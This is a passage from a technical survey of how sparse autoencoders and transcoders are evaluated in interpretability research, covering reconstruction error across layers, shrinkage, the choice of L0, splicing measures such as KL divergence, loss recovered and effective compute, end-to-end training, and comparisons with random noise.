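The GPT-4 law was fitted to a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar laws to every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Most layers had SAEs in only two dictionary sizes, too few to tell whether the error had a floor or was just falling slowly. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out the constant term at first and compared how steeply the error fell with dictionary size.

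The steepness varied considerably between layers. It was high at the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked again about five sixths of the way through, where the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 formula gives at $k = 50$. So the layer that Gao and colleagues studied may be unusually favourable, and the middle layers of GPT-4 could well gain less from larger dictionaries. The size of the error also varied. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it peaked in the middle, fell, and then rose sharply in the last few layers. A higher L0 lowered the error in every layer but didn't change this pattern.

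Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the geometry of the activations. A sum of $k$ latents lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a flat approximation fits well near one point, but its error grows with the square of the distance from that point. With more latents, each approximation can cover a smaller patch, but a surface with more intrinsic dimensions (independent directions in which a point can move) takes many more patches to cover.

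An experiment with TopK SAEs trained on 150 synthetic surfaces varied curvature and intrinsic dimension independently to separate their effects. For surfaces of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature for 9%. For the error left at the largest dictionary size, curvature accounted for 51% of the variation and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

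This is good evidence that curvature can produce something that looks like a floor, but the evidence that it does so in language models is weaker. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the steepness in blocks of layers left out of the fit better than any function of depth that Zaher and colleagues tried. However, they could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model. The order of the floors matched the order of curvature in both models, which could easily be chance with so few layers. The published SAEs of different sizes also had different training budgets, which could affect the slopes.

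### Depth and task in other models

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) report a similar dip in FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's coded health record. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents, 16 of them active, on 384-dimensional activations. On outpatient records, explained variance was 100.0% at the input, 89.1% at layer 3, 84.8% at layer 6 and 86.0% at layer 9, the last. They describe the same U-shape for intensive-care records, but there the last layer had the lowest explained variance of the four, at 88.4% compared with 89.5% at layer 6.

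The perfect score at the input was easy to reach because nearly half of the latents there responded to only one type of token, so the dictionary was close to a list of the vocabulary. By layer 6, only 0.5% of latents did so, and the average latent responded to about 30 types of token. The network had by then combined information from many events, so the same 16 latents had to describe more distinct activations.

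A layer can also score badly because training went wrong. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found unusually low explained variance for the attention output of layer 2, but only with their larger dictionary of about 65,000 latents. A larger dictionary can match a smaller one by leaving its extra latents unused, so the drop must come from training rather than a lack of capacity.

Explained variance also does not show which information the decoder lost. Sainsbury and colleagues trained simple classifiers and regressions on FlatASCEND's SAE latents and on the original activations. Given complete outpatient records, the latents predicted death better, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.811 (AUC is the chance of ranking a patient who died above one who did not). They predicted length of stay much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.133 against 0.673. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that TopK keeps large activations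 for discrete events and discards small ones that encode magnitudes.

Contrary to that explanation, allowing more active latents made predictions of length of stay worse. With 128 active latents, the $R^2$ fell to −0.152, which is worse than always guessing the average. Overfitting may be part of the reason. The advantage in predicting death was also misleading, because complete records include events such as comfort-care orders. When the classifiers had only the first 48 hours of intensive-care records from one of the datasets, the original activations scored 0.914, token counts 0.864 and the latents 0.836.

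### Shrinkage

The training method affects the score as well. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$ made it worthwhile to reduce both strengths by one. This follows from a general rule. Take a single latent whose direction $d$ has length one, and let $p = d \cdot x$. At strength $a$, the loss is

$$\lVert x - a\,d \rVert^2 + \lambda a = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2ap + a^2 + \lambda a.$$

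Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = p - \lambda/2$, whereas the best reconstruction has $a = p$. If the active latents are perpendicular, each one is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, which adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error. The reduction is the same for strong and weak latents, so weak ones lose a larger fraction of their strength. With $\lambda = 2$, a latent that should have strength 10 has strength 9, and one that should have strength 2 has strength 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that this happens even when the encoder has selected the right latents.

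Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the same active latents and directions and searching for the strengths that reconstruct the activations best. In ReLU SAEs the strengths tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs they changed less and showed no bias up or down. But correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so the rest must come from which latents are active or which directions the dictionary contains.

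Shrinkage during training can damage the dictionary itself. Choi and colleagues train dictionaries without an encoder, searching for the latent strengths that minimize each activation's squared error plus an L1 penalty. They can then refit the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty before updating the dictionary. On Pythia-160M, with an L0 of about 110, refitting raised explained variance from 69% to 92%. Without refitting, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents never activated.

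### Decoders at equal L0

Several methods, including JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs, avoid shrinkage by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their strengths. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part.

All of these methods compute every strength in one step with a single linear map, which is fast but inexact. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, a TopK SAE had learned the true directions almost perfectly but explained only 81% of the variance. With the same dictionary and the same 60 active latents, replacing the encoder with a search for the best strengths on each input raised this to 92%, so some of the error came from the encoder.

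Matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Suppose the activation is $(10, 3)$ and the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their dot products with the activation are 10, 9.8 and 3. Keeping the two largest would select the first two latents, which overlap heavily, so using their dot products as strengths would count much of the activation twice. Matching pursuit instead subtracts the first latent's contribution, leaving $(0, 3)$, which the third latent fits exactly. A trained encoder can learn to avoid some of these mistakes, but it has to use the same linear map for every input.

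Choi and colleagues compared the methods on layer 9 of Pythia-160M, training each SAE on 500 million tokens. The table gives the explained variance ($R^2$) for dictionaries with 4 and 16 times as many latents as activation dimensions. The L0 values are approximate for the ReLU SAEs, which had between 31 and 130 active latents.

| Dictionary | L0 | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
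| 4× | 32 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 4× | 64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 4× | 128 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16× | 32 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 16× | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 16× | 128 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

At an L0 of 32 with the smaller dictionary, ReLU leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, four times as much as matching pursuit (4%), and TopK leaves 10%. A ReLU SAE with the larger dictionary and an L0 of about 128 explains slightly less variance than a TopK SAE with the smaller dictionary and half as many active latents. L0 matters more than dictionary size in this range. For TopK, quadrupling L0 from 32 to 128 halves the unexplained share from 10% to 5%, but quadrupling the dictionary size only reduces it to 8%. Sainsbury and colleagues likewise found that making the dictionary more than four times as large as the activation dimension added little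 to the explained share.

The ranking of the newer one-step methods is unclear. Gao et al. found that TopK SAEs reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations about as well as gated SAEs. He et al. chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than the other two. All three improve on ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

Matching pursuit has by far the best reconstruction in the table, but that doesn't necessarily make its dictionaries more useful. In the smaller dictionary, 874 of 3,072 latents were near-duplicates of others. In the larger dictionary, at an L0 of 128, its best single latent was worse at classifying text than any other method's, with an average score of 0.67 compared with 0.72 for TopK.

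### Rebuilding an activation and predicting an output

A transcoder's task is harder than an SAE's because it must approximate a component's computation as well as compress the result. Its error therefore includes both the part of the output that a sparse code cannot represent and the part that the encoder failed to predict.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained both kinds of decoder on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, and in this layer a router sends each token to 8 of 128 small networks, called experts. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 latents and allowed four active latents per selected expert, or 32 per token. They compared this with three other arrangements that also used 32 active latents per token.

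| Arrangement | Rebuilding the outputs | Predicting them from the input |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 51.8% | 43.2% |
| One per position in the router's ranking, 8,192 latents each | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| One per position in the router's ranking, 512 latents each | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| One per expert, with assignments shuffled for each text | 38.7% | 11.8% |

With one dictionary per expert, predicting the expert's output explained 8.6 percentage points less of the variance than reconstructing it. This gap is a rough estimate of how much explained variance is lost by having to compute the output. The loss was much greater in the shuffled arrangement, where a dictionary had no information about which expert's output to predict. An SAE can partly compensate for this because its input is the expert's output.

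The decoders also rank differently on the two tasks. The dictionaries with 8,192 latents reconstructed outputs better than those with 512 but predicted them worse. The gap between an SAE's score and a transcoder's score therefore varies with dictionary size, and choosing a design by how well it reconstructs could lead to a worse transcoder.

The absolute scores are low partly because training was short, at 10 million tokens. The advantage of separate dictionaries may come partly from the model's architecture. Each expert's outputs occupy at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows down where the output can be. Bistras and Johnson tested only one layer and one L0.

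### When the chosen L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an L0 that is too low makes the latents themselves wrong. If so, L0 is not a matter of taste, even though a plot of explained variance against L0 can make it look like a choice between simpler descriptions at low L0 and more accurate ones at high L0.

The reason is that features often occur together. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be perpendicular features, each with strength one when present, and suppose that $f_0$ is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs that contain $f_1$. If the decoder can activate only the latent for $f_1$ on these inputs, it can reduce its error by changing that latent's direction to $f_1 + c f_0$. The average squared error is then

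$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = p$. With $p = 0.6$, mixing in some of $f_0$ lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.24. But the latent now adds some of $f_0$ even when $f_0$ is absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on synthetic data with five features, an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and the latent for each of the four acquired a component of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, so were the components.

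A larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the SAE built from the true features had 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by explained variance at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. At this L0, every latent in the trained SAE was affected by feature mixing. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

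Real networks have no known list of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of the correct L0. If latents mix many features, their directions will tend to align with unrelated activations. In the synthetic data, a measure of this alignment was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the Pythia-160M comparison above covers only 32 to 128, though the right value probably differs between models and layers.

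There may be no single right L0, even for one layer. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to mix fewer features than at an L0 of 200, while others mixed more. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because JumpReLU thresholds can differ between latents.

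## How much do the network's predictions suffer when the reconstruction is used?

Splicing runs the rest of the network on the reconstructions to test whether later layers depend on the information the decoder lost, which explained variance cannot show.

### Splicing step by step

Take an SAE for the residual stream at one layer of a language model. A splicing test has four steps.

1. Run the intact network on a text. Record the activation $x_t$ at every token $t$ and the probabilities $p_t$ that the network gives to each possible next token.
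2. Compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ of each activation.
3. Run the later layers on the reconstructions instead of the activations, with all weights unchanged. This produces new probabilities $q_t$.
4. Compare $q_t$ with $p_t$, or compare how well each predicts the token that actually comes next.

The test normally replaces the activations of all tokens at once. Attention moves information between tokens, so an error at one token can worsen the predictions at later ones. Adding the reconstruction error back is a simple way to check the code, since the later layers then receive the original activations and the outputs should match the intact network's exactly.

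How much the predictions suffer depends on which activations the reconstruction replaces. If it replaces the residual stream, later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the reconstruction. If it replaces an MLP's output, the rest of the residual stream stays exact. A small loss of accuracy from replacing an MLP's output is therefore weaker evidence of a good decoder than the same loss from replacing the residual stream.

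### Cross-entropy increase and KL divergence

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. If $y_t$ is the token that follows token $t$, the increase caused by splicing is

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left[\ln p_t(y_t) - \ln q_t(y_t)\right].$$

The increase in loss is measured in nats because the loss uses natural logarithms. An increase of 0.1 nats means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token falls by about 10%. Gao and colleagues report this increase instead of the spliced network's loss because, even with a perfect reconstruction, the spliced network would have the same loss as the intact network.

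The cross-entropy increase doesn't measure changes in how the network divides the remaining probability among incorrect tokens. Improvements on some predictions can also cancel losses on others. If splicing in the reconstruction doubles the correct token's probability in half of the predictions and halves it in the rest, the increase is zero, although every prediction has changed.

The KL divergence compares the whole set of probabilities:

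$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \ln \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the spliced network reproduces every probability. Suppose that the intact network gives three words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the spliced network gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first word is correct, the loss has not changed at all, but the KL divergence is $0.4 \ln 4 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.42$ nats.

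The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy increase averaged over next tokens drawn from $p_t$, instead of computed on the actual next token. The two measures therefore differ to the extent that the text departs from the network's predictions. The KL divergence does not depend on whether those predictions were right. If the intact network assigns high probability to a wrong token and the splice corrects the error, the KL divergence is large even though the loss falls.

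Interpretability researchers disagree about whether an explanation should preserve all of the network's output probabilities, which KL compares, or only its loss. One argument for KL is that a network's mistakes are part of its behaviour. If the network gives a high probability to the wrong word, something inside it produces that prediction, and a decoder that doesn't reproduce the mistake has missed part of the explanation. The argument for the loss is that some differences between two sets of probabilities may be noise that doesn't need explaining. A fall in the probability of the correct token is good evidence that the splice removed something useful, while a shift among incorrect tokens is harder to interpret.

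KL partly addresses this concern because it weights each token by its original probability. A token whose probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01% contributes only about 0.002 nats. KL seems the better choice for an audit, since an auditor wants to know what the network does whether or not its predictions match the test text. But both measures are averages over tokens, so neither would reveal severe damage in rare situations. A rise of 5 nats on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 nats to the average.

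### Loss recovered

It is hard to tell from a number of nats alone whether a decoder is good. Many papers therefore compare the cross-entropy increase with the damage from ablation, which means removing the activation's information altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses zero ablation, which sets every number in the activation to zero. A decoder that always outputs zero then scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

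Suppose that the intact network has a loss of 2, the spliced network a loss of 3, and the zero-ablated network a loss of 13. The loss recovered is $1 - 1/11$, or 91%, but the spliced network is still a far weaker language model than the intact one. The typical probability of the correct token has fallen from $e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$ to $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$.

The score is high because the ablated network predicts so badly. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the network has computed about the text and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. As Gao and colleagues point out, the resulting loss is so high that even a decoder that explains the network's behaviour very poorly can score well.

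The denominator also varies between sites. Suppose two decoders each raise the loss by 0.01 nats. A decoder at an MLP whose removal raises the loss by 0.05 nats recovers 80% of the loss, while one in the residual stream, where zero ablation raises it by 10 nats, recovers 99.9%. Readers cannot calculate the increase in loss from these percentages unless the paper also gives the intact and ablated losses.

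Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average activation instead of zero. This is usually much less destructive, because the average includes the constant parts of the activation that later layers depend on, such as the massive activations described earlier. It also matches the baseline for explained variance, where a decoder that always outputs the mean scores zero. If mean ablation gave a loss of 8 in the example, the decoder would recover $1 - 1/6$, or 83%. With zero ablation as the baseline, a decoder that always output the mean would recover $5/11$, or 45%, even though its output would be the same for every token.

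Mean ablation is still an easy baseline to beat in the residual stream. It gives the later layers the same vector at every token. With no information about the text, they can do little better than predict from overall word frequencies, and even a very small language model does much better than that.

Researchers who use zero ablation defend it mainly on practical grounds. It keeps new results comparable with earlier papers, and they don't have to decide which text to average over. The choice of ablation also doesn't change the ranking of decoders at one site in one network, because every cross-entropy increase is divided by the same number. These are good reasons to use zero ablation when comparing training methods, but they don't justify reading 91% as the share of the network's behaviour that a decoder explains.

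### Effective compute

Gao and colleagues propose comparing the spliced network with weaker language models instead of a broken one. They ask how much pretraining compute (the computation used to train a model on text) it would take to produce a language model with the same loss as the spliced network. They divide that amount by the original network's pretraining compute to get the share of effective compute that the decoder preserves.

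An illustrative power law shows how this works. Suppose that a network trained with compute $C$ has the loss $L = aC^{-0.05}$, where $a$ is a constant. If splicing raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, the equivalent compute $C'$ satisfies

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{-1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{-20}.$$

A loss 5% higher gives $1.05^{-20} \approx 0.38$, so the spliced network is only as good as one trained with 38% of the compute.

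| Rise in loss | Compute preserved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.03% |

The last row shows the earlier example, in which the loss rose from 2 to 3. The decoder recovers 91% of the loss and preserves 0.03% of the compute.

Gao and colleagues report both measures for GPT-4. When the reconstruction from their SAE with 16 million latents replaced the residual stream at one layer, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation. Both numbers are correct by their own definitions, but a reader who saw only the second would probably conclude that very little was missing.

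The main advantage of effective compute is that it accounts for how hard the last improvements are to obtain. Under the illustrative law, a 0.5-nat increase in cross-entropy preserves 12% of the compute when the loss rises from 4.5 to 5.0 nats, but only 0.3% when it rises from 1.5 to 2.0. A strong network gets most of its easy predictions right with a small part of what it has learned, so a decoder could miss much of the network's internal structure and still raise the loss only slightly. The same KL divergence may therefore mean much more damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, or in a late checkpoint than in an early one.

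Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this on a real training curve. Instead of using a sparse decoder, they split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into small parts and ran the model with only some of them. They then found the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. The intact model's loss was 2.71. A loss of 2.72 corresponded to 82% of the training compute, 2.84 to 27%, and 3.02 to 8%. The illustrative power law would give 39% for a loss of 2.84, so the same rise in loss corresponded to an even larger drop in compute in this model.

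Few papers report effective compute, partly because it is hard to calculate. Besides the SAE and the network, researchers need losses for weaker models of the same kind, or checkpoints from the network's training. Small errors in the fitted curve can also change the result considerably. For example, many scaling laws include a constant loss that no amount of compute can remove. If that constant is 1.5 and the exponent is 0.15, a rise in loss from 2 to 2.1 nats means that the reconstruction preserves 30% of the compute instead of 38%.

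Using checkpoints avoids the need to train other models, but it probably makes the decoder look better than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle comes before that improvement. A model trained from the start for a smaller budget might therefore reach the same loss with less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that comparing percentages across models assumes that developers trained them with similar efficiency.

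Effective compute is also hard to compare between sites, because replacing an attention output usually harms the network's predictions less than replacing the residual stream. Every splicing measure has this limitation, since different parts of a network carry different amounts of information.

A more serious limitation is that two networks with the same loss can have different abilities. A spliced GPT-4 might keep most of its factual knowledge but fail at long calculations, or the reverse. A single compute figure would not distinguish these cases, but testing the spliced network on specific tasks would help. Some researchers also argue that a decoder can be useful for finding particular concepts even if it preserves little compute. This seems right, but this use does not require the decoder to explain most of the network.

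### How well explained variance predicts the damage

Within one family of decoders, explained variance is a good guide to how much the network's predictions suffer. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size, both the cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence closely followed a power law in the squared error. The power law no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. The relation also differed between methods. In GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions and the same squared error.

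Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case where KL divergence and FVU rank methods in opposite orders. They compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement for an MLP, which keeps the most strongly active neurons and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLP initially had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. After they trained one matrix to correct its output, its KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but its FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. Additional correction terms improved the FVU but not the KL divergence.

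Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The result supports this, but they trained the correction partly on KL, whereas researchers normally train transcoders only to reduce the reconstruction error. Some of the correction's advantage may come from that difference, and a fairer test would tune the transcoders on KL as well.

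The next section compares reconstruction errors with random ones of the same size, to test how much an error's direction matters.

### Replacing many layers at once

The GPT-4 result is for a single layer. A full account of how a network computes its outputs would need decoders at many layers, and splicing them all in is a much harder test. Each decoder's error changes the input to the later ones, which add errors of their own. Later decoders also receive inputs unlike the activations they were trained on.

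In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. Small errors in each layer can build up across the network's layers and the four steps it takes to produce an image, so they compared complete images from the original and modified networks instead of relying on the error at each layer.

For language models, the best-known test comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of latent strengths at layer $k$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

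$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k},$$

where the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that latents at layer $k$ write at layer $\ell$. The full replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of every MLP output and leaves attention as it is.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model. The largest had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Predictions matched more often with larger transcoders, and the cross-layer design did better than a separate transcoder for each layer.

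The 50% figure depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only cases in which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting predictions. The rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, because much of it is easy to predict. But the original model was right in every test case, so the replacement model lost the correct answer about half of the time. The match rate also ignores changes in probability that leave the top token in place, and it is not directly comparable with loss recovered or effective compute. Still, with an average error of 11.5% per layer, the replacement model clearly performed substantially worse than the original.

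For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, rather than the full one, to trace how the network handles a particular prompt. The local model keeps the original attention patterns for that prompt and adds the reconstruction error back at each layer. This construction guarantees that its outputs match the original network's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the computation.

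They also tested whether changing the activations affects the local replacement model in the same way as the original model. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Training decoders on the network's output

A decoder trained on squared error has no reason to favour the directions that matter most to later layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs on the output itself. At each training step they splice in the reconstruction, run the rest of the network with its weights frozen, and adjust the SAE to reduce

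$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \phi \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ are the latent strengths and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss does not contain the reconstruction error at all.

They also trained a version with a third loss term, the squared difference between the spliced and intact networks' activations at all later layers. The table compares three SAEs that increase cross-entropy by similar amounts, all for the middle of GPT-2 small.

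| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training SAEs end to end, on the network's output, gave the same cross-entropy increase as the standard SAE with 60% fewer active latents per token (L0). At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably improve it. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long because every step runs the later layers and backpropagates through them.

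End-to-end SAEs reconstruct the activation much less accurately than standard SAEs. In the earlier example with $x = (3, 2, 1)$, the next layer used only the part of the activation along $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$. A decoder that output just this vector would leave an error of $(3, 1.2, 1.6)$, whose squared length is 13 compared with 14 for the activation, but the network's output would not change. The standard SAE loss would penalize this solution heavily, while an end-to-end SAE could reach a KL of zero with one active latent.

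In this example the end-to-end decoder has only dropped what the network doesn't use, which is arguably an improvement. But the same freedom allows a decoder to produce activations that the network never produces, which later layers turn into the right output by another route. Braun and colleagues found that plain end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than standard ones, both at the splice and at every later layer, which suggests that this may happen. The version trained on later activations had nearly the same error as the standard SAE in later layers, but a higher error at the splice.

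Braun and colleagues respond to the objection that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is reasonable to train for this directly. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a low KL is weaker evidence about a decoder trained to minimize it. The later activations are a useful additional check, at least when the training loss did not include them.

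#### Short fine-tuning

Full end-to-end training may not be necessary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. The loss for this stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right),$$

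where Karvonen resets $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms have equal size. Without this factor, they can differ by 50 to 1,000 times, depending on the model and layer.

Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. In SAEs with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half as long. It did worse with 20 active latents, where training had not converged.

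Much of the damage from standard SAEs seems easy to correct. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, which is a very restricted adjustment, achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Adding a small correction after the SAE also worked, but it helped very little once Karvonen had fine-tuned the SAE, which suggests that both methods remove mostly the same error. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that KL fine-tuning can also improve transcoders.

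Fine-tuning also avoids most of the trade-off with explained variance if the training loss still includes the squared error. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the spliced network's loss was almost the same as with both terms but the squared error was much worse, so there is little reason to drop the squared-error term.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a trained SAE fixed and make low-rank adjustments to the language model's weights so that it works better with the reconstructions. This reduced the cross-entropy increase by 30% to 55% for SAEs from Gemma Scope. However, the improved score is for the altered network. It does not mean that the SAE explains more of the original one, which is what an auditor would usually want to know.

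#### What happens to the latents

Better predictions do not always come with better latents. Karvonen tested the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench. The ReLU SAEs became substantially better at detecting known concepts with single latents, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower on several tests than other SAEs with a similar cross-entropy increase. Karvonen suggests this may be because end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so the tokens in each batch are correlated.

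End-to-end training can also make the dictionary less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and matched each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction and 0.44 for those trained on the output. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35. If many different dictionaries produce nearly the same output, a good splicing score gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

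When decoders are used at several layers, the result also depends on how they were combined during training. Each transcoder can read either the intact network's activations or those altered by earlier replacements. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model and found that end-to-end transcoders could do well in the arrangement they were trained in. With 16 active latents and intact inputs, cross-entropy rose by about 0.23 nats. But the transcoders overfitted to their training arrangement, apparently because they had learned to compensate for a specific pattern of errors.

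*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a bridging loss to training, which is meant to make the decoders' outputs work with the network's later layers. Without it, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose in several kinds of replacement, most when transcoders replaced the network's final layers.

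## Do reconstruction errors do more damage than random noise of the same size?

Any change to an activation is likely to change the network's output somewhat, so some of the damage from splicing in a reconstruction comes from the size of the error alone. To measure how much depends on the error's direction, researchers compare this damage with the damage from splicing in a random point at the same distance from the original activation. If the reconstruction does more damage, the decoder's errors fall in directions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

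### The original test on GPT-2

Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, introduced this comparison in March 2024. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, on 2 million tokens of text in passages of 128 tokens. The test used published residual-stream SAEs that were trained with an L1 penalty and had 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions.

For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee drew a random point $x'$ such that

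$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert.$$

One way to make random noise of the same size is to draw 768 independent numbers from a normal distribution, scale the vector to the length of the reconstruction error, and add it to $x$. This noise is called isotropic because it favours no direction. Gurnee replaced the activations of one layer at a time, at every token, and measured the KL divergence and the cross-entropy increase.

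The reconstructions did more damage than the random points at every layer. Their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and they raised the loss by about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference in averages did not come from just a few extreme tokens. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the network represents.

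### What the controls rule out

Gurnee also tested replacements that shared only some properties with the reconstruction.

| Replacement | What it shares with the reconstruction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Everything | High |
| Reconstruction rescaled to the original length | Direction | Slightly higher |
| Random point at equal distance | Size of the error | Much lower |
| Random point at equal cosine similarity | Angle to the original activation | Much lower |
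| Original activation at the reconstruction's length | Length | Almost zero |

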